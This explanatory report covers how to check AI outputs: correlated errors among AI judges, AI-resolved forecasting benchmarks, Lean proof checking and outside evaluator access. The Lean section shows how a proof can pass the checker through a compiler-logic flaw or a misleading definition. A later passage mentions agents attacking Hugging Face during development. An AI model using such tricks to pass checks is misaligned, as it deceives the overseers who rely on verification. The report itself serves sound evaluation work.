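A majority vote fails when most voters share a mistake. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then selecting the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

Their example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues work through an illustration with these numbers:

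| Respondents | Share | Vote | Predicted share of yes votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 80% | Yes | 95% |
| Informed | 20% | No | 80% |

The average prediction is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92% yes. Only 80% vote yes, so "no" is more popular than expected and wins. The informed minority's votes pull the yes share below what the majority expects, and because the minority knows the others will wrongly vote yes, it also predicts a high yes share.

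If nobody has heard of Harrisburg, everyone votes yes, and the average prediction is still 95%. The actual share of yes votes, 100%, exceeds the prediction, so the rule selects the wrong answer. A group of models that learned the same misconception would fail in this way.

The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote when applied to people's answers across 490 items, including state capitals, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, but it gave no consistent advantage with language models. The models were much better at predicting each other's votes than at judging whether their own answers were correct.

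The language-model study contradicts itself about how the rule performed on Humanity's Last Exam. Its main text reports that choosing the opposite of the rule's answer was right 80% of the time, while an appendix reports large gains from the rule. The results for individual models show no large gains, because the rule was right on 8% to 29% of the questions, almost the same range as a majority vote. The 80% isn't evidence against this particular rule either, because on yes-or-no questions, reversing the answers of any method that is right 20% of the time makes them right 80% of the time.

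### A familiar puzzle in unfamiliar words

Models may also agree because they all remember the answer to a well-known problem. An evaluator can check this by changing the problem's surface details while keeping its logic, then seeing whether agreement falls when accuracy does.

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, did this with a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides might be E, K, 4 and 7. The task is to choose the cards that could disprove the rule that a vowel always has an even number on its back. The right choice is E and 7. Many people choose E and 4, but the 4 can't break the rule whatever is on its back.

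Shao used records of 100 groups of people who had discussed the puzzle online. Shao gave each person's initial answer to a separate AI agent and told the agent to argue from it. The agents discussed the puzzle and then gave final answers. All were copies of one DeepSeek model, which ran in a chat mode and in a reasoning mode that works through a problem before replying. In another version, four ordinary words (maple, birch, lantern and candle) replaced the letters and numbers.

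| Groups | All members agreed | Agreed on the right cards | Agreed on wrong cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, original puzzle | 24.0% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Chat mode, original | 86.0% | 54.0% | 32.0% |
| Chat mode, new words | 80.0% | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| Reasoning mode, original | 96.0% | 84.0% | 12.0% |
| Reasoning mode, new words | 98.7% | 24.7% | 74.0% |

In reasoning mode, unanimous groups were right 88% of the time on the original puzzle and 25% of the time with the new words. Agreement was 96.0% on the original and 98.7% with the new words, so someone who saw only the level of agreement would have had no sign that accuracy had dropped.

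The human figure of 24.0% is low partly because some people never posted a message, and their last recorded choice counted as their final answer. In the 45 groups where everyone took part, people agreed 51.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for the reasoning agents that replayed the same groups.

The new words also made the rule less natural, so the reworded puzzle may have been harder as well as less familiar. The fall in accuracy so doesn't prove that the model had memorised the original answer. Most of the reworded groups ran only once. A second model, Qwen3-14B, agreed on wrong cards in 42.0% of groups, but Shao tested it only on the original puzzle.

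Every group consisted of copies of one model, so the results apply more to asking one model repeatedly than to using a panel of models from several companies. The agents also read each other's messages. When Shao hid the messages on the original puzzle, chat-mode agreement fell from 87.0% to 31.0%, and agreement on wrong cards fell from 32.0% to 4.7%. Reasoning agents still agreed in 91.0% of groups, always on the right cards. Shao didn't hide the messages on the reworded puzzle, so it remains unclear whether the reasoning agents made the same mistake separately or persuaded each other. The chat-mode result is enough reason for an evaluator to keep judges from seeing each other's verdicts.

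Discussion can spread errors in other models too. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how eight small open models revise their beliefs after hearing from another agent, then simulated populations of 10,000 agents that follow the measured pattern. With four of the eight models, the populations gradually came to believe false claims with confidence.

The tax developer could use the same method by setting 100 questions in an invented country and stating its tax bands in full in each question. The lawyer can still calculate the answers. If the judges' accuracy falls by 30 points and their unanimity hardly changes, their unanimity on the original questions is weak evidence that their answers are correct. If their accuracy doesn't change, that would be reassuring about these questions, but not about questions that depend on knowing the real law.

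### Three models and two human raters

For some material, nobody can calculate the right answer, so human judgement is the only available reference. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) studied why school pupils give wrong answers in online mathematics lessons. A pupil may have misunderstood an idea, chosen the wrong operation or made a slip while using a sound method, and each of these errors requires different help.

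Two researchers independently labelled 100 lesson excerpts with one of five causes, or with "not applicable" if the excerpt gave too little information. They agreed on 71. If they had labelled at random, using each label as often as it appears in the final human set, they would have agreed on 28%, which gives a kappa of about (0.71 − 0.28)/0.72 = 0.60. The reported kappa, based on each rater's own initial labels, is 0.588. They then settled the other 29 by discussion, without seeing any model's answers.

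| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Two human raters, before discussion | 0.588 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 with one another | 0.755 to 0.781 |
| Each model with the final human labels | 0.524 to 0.597 |
| The models' majority vote with the final human labels | 0.568 |

If chance agreement is around 30%, the models matched each other on roughly 84% of the excerpts and the human labels on roughly 69%. If each model departed from the human labels independently, and with the same probability on every excerpt, two models would agree on at most 0.69² + 0.31² = 57% of them. Much of their agreement must therefore come from departing from the human labels on the same excerpts, often in the same direction.

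The direction was usually towards "conceptual gap", the label for a pupil who has misunderstood a mathematical idea. The human labels put 21 excerpts under "not applicable", while each model put only 9 or 10 there. In one of those 21, the recording cut out before the pupil finished the calculation, and all three models labelled it a conceptual gap. Like the random strings, these excerpts contain no basis for a diagnosis, but they come from real lessons.

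The same figures would also appear if the human labels contained many errors that the models avoided. The raters' initial kappa of 0.588 shows that the task is hard, and the models agreed with the final labels about as well as the raters had agreed with each other. The excerpts with too little information support the human labels, but they cover only part of the disagreement. A new expert could resolve more of it by reviewing the excerpts on which all three models contradict the human label, seeing both labels without knowing which came from people.

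The sample is also small and contains many difficult cases by design, so the exact figures won't apply to other lessons. A stronger Gemini model at maximum reasoning effort did no better, scoring 0.594.

### Where agreement does track the truth

Agreement between models can still be evidence that an answer is right. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different developers solve the same problems separately. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, they agreed unanimously on 85% of the problems, and 99.5% of those answers were right. On the harder AIME competition, every unanimous answer was right. Unanimous answers were right less often on graduate-level science (76.9%) and on the broad MMLU-Pro benchmark (70.2%).

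The perfect AIME record covers only the problems on which all four models agreed. Two of the models disagreed on at least 60% of the 60 problems, so the four were unanimous on 24 at most. Even 24 right answers out of 24 are compatible with a true error rate of about 12%. The science results also look odd, because the panel's most common answer was right on only 37% of the questions, while Ding found that one panel member, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right on 63% of a sample from the same benchmark. Some of the panel's errors may therefore come from how the study collected or marked the answers.

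Liu calls the share of questions on which all the models give the same wrong answer the *shared-error floor*. No threshold for agreement can remove these errors, because agreement is already complete. For M models with average accuracy a and error correlation ρ, the formula is

floor = s^M × Π [((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j)], multiplied over every j from 0 to M − 1, where k = 1/ρ − 1

The product is the probability that all M models are wrong. The other quantity, s, is the probability that a model, when wrong, gives the most tempting wrong answer.

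Four models that are each right 80% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.4 (about the level found in the panels described earlier), are all wrong on 5.0% of questions. The figure would be 0.16% if their errors were independent. If a wrong model gives the tempting answer half the time (s = 0.5), the minimum share of questions on which all four agree on a wrong answer is only 0.3%, because the models' wrong answers usually differ. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so s is 1 and the minimum is 5.0%.

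This limits how far the mathematics results apply to AI judges. Four models that independently arrive at 3,187 have probably solved the problem, since they could have reached many other numbers by mistake. Agreement among four judges that mark an answer "right" is weaker evidence, because they have only two verdicts to choose from. Where possible, an evaluator should therefore have the judges work out their own answers and compare those, instead of asking for a verdict.

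The model's competence matters as well as the format. Ding measured how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question 50 times. Consistency correlated positively with accuracy in every test, but only weakly or moderately, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. When GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to a science question at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases.

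*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested four models, in two modes each, on which way the symbols on eye charts pointed. Agreement with the models' majority answer had a correlation of 0.998 with accuracy. This result is partly circular, because each model's answers helped to form the majority. The study also identifies a chart on which agreement would be misleading, because every symbol pointed right and the models tended to answer "right" whichever way a symbol pointed.

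Disagreement between models can help identify errors even where agreement proves little. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how improbable one model's answer is according to a second model, and finds that this predicts errors better than the first model's own uncertainty. The later conference version of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' study, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, also accepts that agreement patterns may help flag questions for extra checking.

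### Measuring what agreement is worth

An evaluator can test whether a panel's agreement is evidence of the truth by comparing how often its judges unanimously accept right answers with how often they unanimously accept wrong ones. The ratio of the first rate to the second is the factor by which unanimous acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right, as in the earlier calculation for two checkers. If the ratio is 1, unanimous acceptance leaves those odds unchanged.

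Suppose the tax developer's lawyer has marked answers on settled rules and on rules that changed in the past year. Three judges then mark the same answers without seeing the lawyer's marks.

| | Settled rules | Recently changed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that all three judges accept | 135 of 150 (90%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Wrong answers that all three judges accept | 5 of 50 (10%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
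| Odds from unanimous acceptance | 9 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |

Unanimity among the judges is good evidence on settled rules but nearly worthless on recently changed ones, because the judges accept the outdated answers too. Combining the two groups would give odds of about 2.5 to 1, which is wrong for both. The developer should therefore choose the groups before looking at the verdicts, based on where it expects the judges to share errors, such as on recent changes, common misconceptions and questions with missing information.

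Strong claims about unanimous verdicts need large samples. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the answers the panel unanimously accepts are wrong, the lawyer would have to check a random sample of about 300 and find no mistakes, since a panel with a 1% error rate would pass that check 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5% of the time. The lawyer would have to repeat the check for each kind of question the claim covers.

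## Deciding whether a prediction came true

After the event, a resolver records what happened, and the forecaster's score depends on that record. Just as an AI judge can share the mistakes of the system it grades, an AI resolver can share the forecaster's mistakes, and a wrong forecast may then count as correct.

### The Brier score

The standard score for probability forecasts is the *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average of the squared errors used in earlier examples:

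Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the forecast probability of event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is certain and right every time scores 0, one who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, as defined earlier. If the true probability is q and the forecast doesn't influence the event, the expected score for announcing p is

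q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, so no forecaster can avoid it. The second is zero only when p equals q.

It takes many questions to reveal a small difference in forecasting skill. Suppose each event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 70% while another says 60%. The better forecaster's expected advantage in squared error is 0.1² = 0.01 per question, and luck outweighs this in a short test. The expected advantage matches its 95% margin of error only after about 320 questions. Few evaluators can afford to have people write and resolve that many, so some now use AI for both.

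### What makes a question resolvable

A question is resolvable if two careful people who look it up separately will reach the same answer. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) gave their question-writing agents detailed instructions for making questions resolvable. The first three examples below are slightly simplified from those instructions.

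| Requirement | A question that fails | How to repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Defined terms | Will Putin and Zelensky meet before 2026? | Say what counts as a meeting |
| An observable event | Will China and Taiwan go to war? | Ask whether either fires more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours |
| A source that will exist | Will AI investment pass $150 billion, according to Gartner, McKinsey or a similar firm? | Name a regular publication that already reports the figure |
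| A fixed period | Will the next budget raise the tax threshold? | Give a start date, an end date and a time zone |

The evaluator also needs a rule for *annulling* a question (dropping it without a score), because sources can disappear unexpectedly. A US government shutdown made one question in the study unanswerable by stopping the data collection it relied on. The annulment rule belongs in the registration, like the rule for tests that break down.

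Resolving a question is a different task from forecasting it, and a model can be good at one and bad at the other. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) compares resolution to fact-checking, since the resolver has to find evidence about a past event and apply the question's criteria to it. A forecaster needs good *calibration*, which means that events it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

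### Questions written and resolved by AI

Bosse and colleagues work at the company FutureSearch. They automated the whole process:

1. In late September and early October 2025, AI agents read 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, and proposed 14,073 rough questions about the rest of the year. Other agents rewrote each one with precise criteria.
2. More agents rated the questions. Only those with top marks for quality, clarity and resolvability survived, and 1,499 remained after the removal of duplicates.
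3. In late October, agents searched the web for evidence on each question. Language models later turned the evidence into probabilities.
4. In January 2026, three copies of Gemini 3 Pro looked up every outcome on the web. Two of them had the same prompt and the third had a different one.
5. When the three disagreed, Claude Opus 4.5 acted as a tiebreaker.

The resolvers recorded that 436 events happened and 1,058 did not, and they annulled five questions. The three Gemini copies disagreed on 131 questions, or 8.7%. The two copies with the same prompt disagreed with each other 70 times, while each disagreed with the third copy 100 to 102 times. Where there was a Gemini majority, Opus's answer matched it 74% of the time.

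An expert forecaster then checked a random 100 questions by hand and found four errors. One event was recorded as having happened when it hadn't, another was recorded as not having happened when it had, and two questions should have been annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate the error rate at 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The estimate is above the observed 4% because their statistical method in effect adds one imaginary error and one imaginary correct answer to the sample, giving 5 out of 102.

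The expert would have annulled three of the 100 questions, but the system annulled only one of them. If the same rate holds for the full set, the system should have annulled between 16 and 126 questions instead of five. All five annulments came from Opus, and the Gemini copies alone would have made none. Gemini tended to accept a search snippet without checking whether the question's criteria allowed that source.

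For example, one question was whether the US Department of Transportation would list certain road-safety grants on its website between 15 October and 31 December. Gemini found a "last updated" date within that period on the current page and recorded an answer. Depending on its prompt, Opus either determined that the current page couldn't settle the question or found saved copies of the page from the right dates.

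An accuracy of about 95% is good enough for many purposes, but the error rate could well be higher on unfiltered questions that people write for their own reasons. The filter in step 2 kept only about 11% of the questions, and one of its tests was whether an AI agent would be able to resolve them.

The tiebreaker is also less of a safeguard than it seems, because Opus saw only the 131 disputed questions. Copies of one model alone decided the other 1,368. Kohli's nine different judges were wrong on 9.1% of the items they all agreed on, and three copies of the same model have even more in common.

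### Events that left no trace

Bosse and colleagues identify two kinds of question that AI resolvers find especially hard. One is whether something obscure did not happen. If the United States had attacked Greenland, everyone would have heard, so a search that finds nothing is enough to show that it didn't. But one of their questions asked whether the EU or Italy would formalise the financing or publish a tender for extending an undersea cable to East Africa, and such a tender could appear without any newspaper mentioning it.

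Suppose an event has a 30% chance of having happened, which is close to the share of successes in the study. If a search would find 99% of such events, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 0.4%. If it would find only half of them, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 18% (0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7)), so a resolver that records "no" whenever it finds nothing will be wrong on nearly one in five of the questions where it does so.

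The other weakness is finding information behind a search form. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list under particular executive orders. The answer is in a public database, but getting it requires filling in the form. The Gemini agents relied on ordinary search results, found nothing and recorded the wrong answer. According to Bosse and colleagues, nearly all the AI research tools they had tried struggled with interactive pages and with extracting specific figures from long PDFs.

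A forecaster may make the same mistake as the resolver, even if the two come from different companies. For example, it might search the same web, find no sign of an upcoming tender and forecast 10%. If the tender then appears but goes unnoticed, the resolver will find no report of it and conclude that there was no tender, and the forecaster will get an excellent score for a bad forecast.

### When the best forecaster is also the resolver

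Bosse and colleagues used the resolved questions to compare five forecasters. Gemini 3 Pro came first, and it was also the main resolver.

| Forecaster | Model that gathered the evidence | Brier score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | 0.134 | 0.123 to 0.146 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.149 | 0.141 to 0.157 |
| GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 | 0.155 | 0.146 to 0.163 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 | 0.155 to 0.176 |
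| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.179 | 0.168 to 0.191 |

Always forecasting 29%, the share of events recorded as successes, would have scored 0.207, so all five had some skill. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5 by 0.015.

A shared mistake could easily produce a lead of that size. Suppose five questions out of 100 each ask whether a different new law will appear in an official journal by 31 December. The forecaster wrongly treats a law as published once parliament has passed it, and gives each question a probability of 0.9. Parliament passes all five laws in December, but the journal publishes them in January, so the correct answer to each question is no. A resolver with the same misconception sees that the laws have passed and resolves all five questions as yes.

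| | Correct record | Resolver's record |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on each of the five questions | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.1² = 0.01 |
| Contribution to the average over 100 questions | 0.0405 | 0.0005 |

The forecaster's Brier score improves by 0.04, more than twice the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.

How much this changes a comparison depends on the rival's forecasts. If two forecasters give probabilities a and b, and the resolver records a failed event as a success, the first gains 2(a − b) on the second. A forecaster who said 0.9 gains 0.8 per question on a rival who said 0.5, or 0.04 over the whole test. Against a rival who correctly said 0.2, the gain is 1.4 per question, or 0.07 overall. If the rival also said 0.9, the mistake improves both scores equally and the ranking stays the same.

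Resolver errors unrelated to the forecasts tend to hurt good forecasters. A forecaster who gives each of 100 events a probability of 0.9 should get a Brier score of 0.01 if they all happen, but five random resolver errors would worsen it to 0.05.

Bosse and colleagues did not test whether Gemini 3 Pro benefited from resolving its own forecasts. They checked the ranking by drawing questions at random from their set, with repeats, 10,000 times, and Gemini 3 Pro came first every time. This only tests whether the ranking depends on the choice of questions, because every draw keeps the resolver's answers, including the wrong ones.

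Any effect was probably modest. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 worked from the same evidence, which GPT-5 had gathered, so an error in it would have made both forecasts worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a relative of the resolver, did worse than GPT-5, although it also used different evidence. And if GPT-5 had forecast 50% on the affected questions, a false lead of 0.015 would have required about 28 mistakes like those in the example. At an error rate of 4.9%, the resolver made about 73 errors of all kinds, so more than a third of them would have had to favour Gemini strongly, with none favouring GPT-5. Part of the lead could still be false. The comparison also assumes that Gemini 3 Pro, released near the end of 2025, had not already learned any of the outcomes it forecast.

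A comparison between two versions of the same forecaster is safer. In another experiment, Gemini 3 Pro forecast 500 of the questions with and without extra research on related subquestions. The research improved its score from 0.141 to 0.132. Any habits that Gemini shared with the resolver would have helped both versions about equally. (The extra research came out ahead in 94.4% of random draws, so luck remains a possible explanation.)

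### A different resolver and a human audit

The first remedy is to use a resolver from a different model family than the forecasters. Changing the company alone may help little, because Chen found that errors were almost as strongly correlated between families as within them. Changing the evidence helps more. If the forecaster relied on news searches, the resolver should use the court register, the official journal or the statistics office, and ordinary code can often read a published figure without a model. The evaluator should choose the resolver before seeing any scores and shouldn't show it the forecasts.

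An evaluator who has already used a forecaster as the resolver can have a resolver from another company judge the same predictions, then publish the scores under both sets of judgments. If the forecasters' ranking differs between the two, the evaluator should not rely on the ranking.

The second remedy is for a person to check a random sample. The resolver's prompt in this study made such checks easier by instructing the agents to list every link and search they had used and to point out weak steps in their own reasoning. Even so, a careful check with AI assistance took 13 minutes per question on average. At that rate, 100 questions would take about 22 hours, and all 1,499 would take about 325 hours.

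A sample of 100 questions can show that a resolver is roughly 95% accurate, but it is too small to confirm a narrow lead. In the five-laws example, a random audit of 100 questions would estimate the forecaster's undeserved gain at about 0.04, with a margin of error of 0.034. Reducing that margin to 0.015, the size of Gemini 3 Pro's lead, would take about 520 questions and 113 hours.

An evaluator can protect a ranking with less work by first checking the questions on which the two forecasters differ most, since a wrongly recorded outcome affects the ranking most there. The evaluator has to select these questions by the size of the difference alone, because checking only the questions that one forecaster lost would correct the errors that hurt it but not the ones that helped it. The random sample is still necessary, because the selected questions don't show how often the resolver is wrong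 in general.

### What a proof checker guarantees

For a mathematical claim, a *proof checker* can replace the resolver. The author writes the claim and its proof in a formal language, and the checker tests every step. In Lean, a widely used system of this kind, the *kernel* does this testing. It accepts a proof only if the claim follows from the stated definitions and *axioms*, the assumptions that need no proof. A confident tone, a popular misconception and the author's identity have no effect on the result.

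The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that it is the statement they meant to prove. Suppose a formal definition of running time counts an enormous search as a single step. An AI could then give a valid proof that a slow algorithm is fast, and Lean's kernel would accept it, even though the algorithm would still be slow on a real computer. A person has to read the definitions to notice the mistake. Another language model could help, but it might make the same mistake.

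The display can also mislead someone who looks only for the sign that Lean has accepted a proof. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows a nonsensical few-line proof with Lean's blue check marks beside it. The company had found a flaw in a function that cuts a piece out of a text. If the piece starts at an astronomically distant position, the function's logical definition returns an empty text, but the compiled program returned the whole text. Together the two results imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and anything can be proved from that contradiction.

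The proof relied on an extra axiom, in effect the assumption that the compiled program can be trusted, and not on a fault in the kernel. Lean's command for listing axioms revealed the extra axiom, and the Lean developers fixed the discrepancy within five days. The Lean Language Reference groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately deceptive ones and recommends a stricter procedure for both.

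1. Someone trustworthy writes a *challenge file* that contains the claim and its definitions but no proof.
2. The AI or its developer submits a second file with the same claim and a proof.
3. A program called comparator builds the proof in a sandbox, then exports it and checks the exported copy outside.
4. The proof passes only if the claim and all its definitions match the challenge file exactly, it uses no axioms beyond those allowed, and every kernel accepts it. In the strictest mode there are several kernels, written independently.

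This resembles the separation of work and grading described earlier. The kernels also work like a panel of judges, since a programming error can let a false proof through only if it affects all of them. The main remaining risk is a mistake in the challenge file, which adding more kernels cannot reduce. The person who wants to know the answer should therefore write the file, preferably before the AI starts work.

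### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a problem about logical formulas built from many small conditions, each involving three variables that can be true or false. The task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies all the conditions. With 100 variables, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations to try. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by two theorists, states the hypothesis as the claim that there is some number c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn), where n is the number of variables.

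OpenAI's manuscript gives an algorithm whose running time, apart from less important factors, is 2 raised to a constant multiple of

n × log log n / √(log n)

The fraction multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows. For any c, the exponent therefore eventually falls below cn, so the hypothesis is false.

Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, points out that the Lean proof's formula has (log log n)² where the manuscript's has log log n, so the proof does not cover the manuscript's sharper bound. Both bounds shrink to zero and either one refutes the hypothesis, but the Lean version shrinks more slowly. With base-2 logarithms and constants ignored, the manuscript's fraction is about 0.06 when n is 2^65,536, while the Lean version's is still 1.

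Somebody still had to confirm that the formal statement describes ordinary 3-SAT and an ordinary notion of running time. Szeider, an outsider, did so within a day. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* reports that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result for the weaker bound, and deliberately does not assess the proof itself. This division of labour is sensible because the kernel can check thousands of steps that would be tedious for a reader, and a specialist can judge whether the definitions are right.

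Szeider also calculated that the algorithm tries all the combinations on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses (the small conditions in the formula). No computer could store a larger input, so the refutation doesn't mean that 3-SAT problems can now be solved quickly, even though the proof is right.

OpenAI chose which result to announce and published the formal statement, but it could not adjust the hypothesis to fit the proof, because Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi had introduced it in 1999. According to Computational Complexity, the two agreed to study and verify the result with a third theorist, Ryan Williams. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs, and Anthropic released its own. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes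 asking outside experts to organise groups to examine them.

Selective reporting also does less harm with proofs than with forecasts. A forecaster who seals 32 predictions and reveals only the one that came true hasn't demonstrated any skill, but a valid proof remains valid however many failed attempts came before it. The failures do matter when measuring how good a system is at mathematics, so the evaluator then needs a list of problems fixed in advance and the result on each one.

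### Measuring proteins in a laboratory

An experiment can also resolve a claim about the physical world without relying on anyone's opinion. Suppose a developer announces that its model can design new proteins, each meant to bind (attach) to one of five target molecules. A laboratory makes and tests 200 of the designs, and 22 (11%) bind.

Whether a protein binds does not depend on how many models predict that it will. The 89% that failed also show that the system could fail the test, which is hard to show for an evaluation in which an AI judge approves nearly everything.

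Without a baseline, readers can't learn much about the model from the percentage. If specialised biology programs helped to produce or choose the designs, the percentage reflects the combined performance of the model and those programs. To find out what the developer's model contributed, an evaluator would send the laboratory a second batch of designs for the same targets, produced by the specialised programs without the model.

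The measurement can also be wrong. Suppose 11% of the proteins tested register as binding. If the test has a false positive rate of 2%, meaning that it registers binding for 2% of proteins that don't bind, then about 9% of the proteins tested actually bind. If the rate is 10%, only about 1% do, and most of the positive results are false. Laboratories can measure this rate by including proteins known not to bind, without telling the people who read the results which ones they are.

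A developer that reports on its own model can favour it without altering any measurements, by picking targets known to be easy or by deciding after seeing the results how strongly a design must attach to its target to count as a success. To prevent this, an outside laboratory could choose the targets and set the threshold before the model produces any designs. The developer would then publish a commitment to the full list of designs, so that readers could count the failures too.

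## What outside evaluators need and what they have been able to verify

Outside evaluators need an AI company's permission to test its unreleased models or learn how it uses them internally, whereas a laboratory can test a protein without help from the company that designed it. The AI company decides who gets access, what they see and often how much they may publish, so it can still influence the result of an outside evaluation.

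### Five things a developer may control

| Question | How the developer could affect the result | What to require |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | An evaluator that wants another contract softens its findings | Pooled or public funding, or at least a published list of every payment and free service |
| Who chooses the questions? | The developer picks the risks on which it expects to look good | The evaluator sets the questions and the standard for passing |
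| What access does the evaluator get? | The evaluator sees a version whose filters hide what the model can do | A public list of what the evaluator requested and what the developer refused |
| Who can delay, redact or veto the report? | Bad findings appear late, without their evidence, or never | No veto, a short fixed delay, and redaction only in categories agreed beforehand |
| Who can end the arrangement? | The developer withdraws access after a critical report | A minimum term, and a public explanation if either side leaves early |

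Brundage and colleagues also propose cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the work well, but their employers would benefit from more of it.

A veto does most damage when outsiders don't know how many evaluators the developer has hired. Suppose an evaluator gives a favourable report on 80% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. If the developer announces a single evaluation in advance, a favourable report multiplies the odds that the system is safe by 4. Suppose instead that the developer secretly hires five such evaluators with independent errors and publishes only a favourable report. At least one report will be favourable for nearly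 every safe system, but also for 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of unsafe ones, so the published report multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Announcing every engagement before the work starts prevents this, just as a public list of commitments exposes a forecaster who seals 32 predictions.

### How much an evaluator can see

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access.

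| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | *Black-box*: the evaluator sends prompts and reads the outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | *Grey-box*: the evaluator also sees some internals, such as the probability of each possible next word | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | *White-box*: the evaluator sees all the internals and can retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

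Grey-box access helps most with rare behaviour. If a model begins its answer with a particular forbidden phrase once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who collects 1,000 answers has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. An evaluator who can see the model's probabilities can calculate the rate directly, but only for phrases someone thought to check.

Evaluators need time as much as access. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest category in their scheme is more than 20 working days. An evaluator with a few days can run its existing tests but has little time to design new ones or investigate an odd result.

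Brundage and colleagues propose a different scale of four *AI Assurance Levels*, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. At the first level, which they considered the best existing practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At the second, their near-term goal for leading developers, auditors see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level. Brundage and colleagues judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible, so even in a good audit today, auditors have to assume that the company isn't seriously deceiving them.

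An evaluator can score high on one scale and low on the other, since full white-box access to a finished model reveals little about what the company did with earlier versions. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and that many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. A test of the final version could not have caught the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which agents carried out during development.

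AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations instead of levels. As Charnock and colleagues quote it, evaluators need "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". People can easily disagree about what is sufficient. The standard may be more useful as a common format for disclosing the conditions of an evaluation, so that readers can compare evaluations.

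These assessments can also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion and withdraw the conclusion when an assumption stops being true, for example because the company has released a new model.

### What the law requires

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, but it does not require them to use outside evaluators. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Signatories commit to using qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a search finds nobody qualified.

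The Code calls for "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues say this can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and match these standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. If regulators accept that reading, a developer could meet the Code with black-box access. Unlike private evaluators, the European Commission has the power under Article 92 of the Act to evaluate a model itself and to appoint independent experts to do so.

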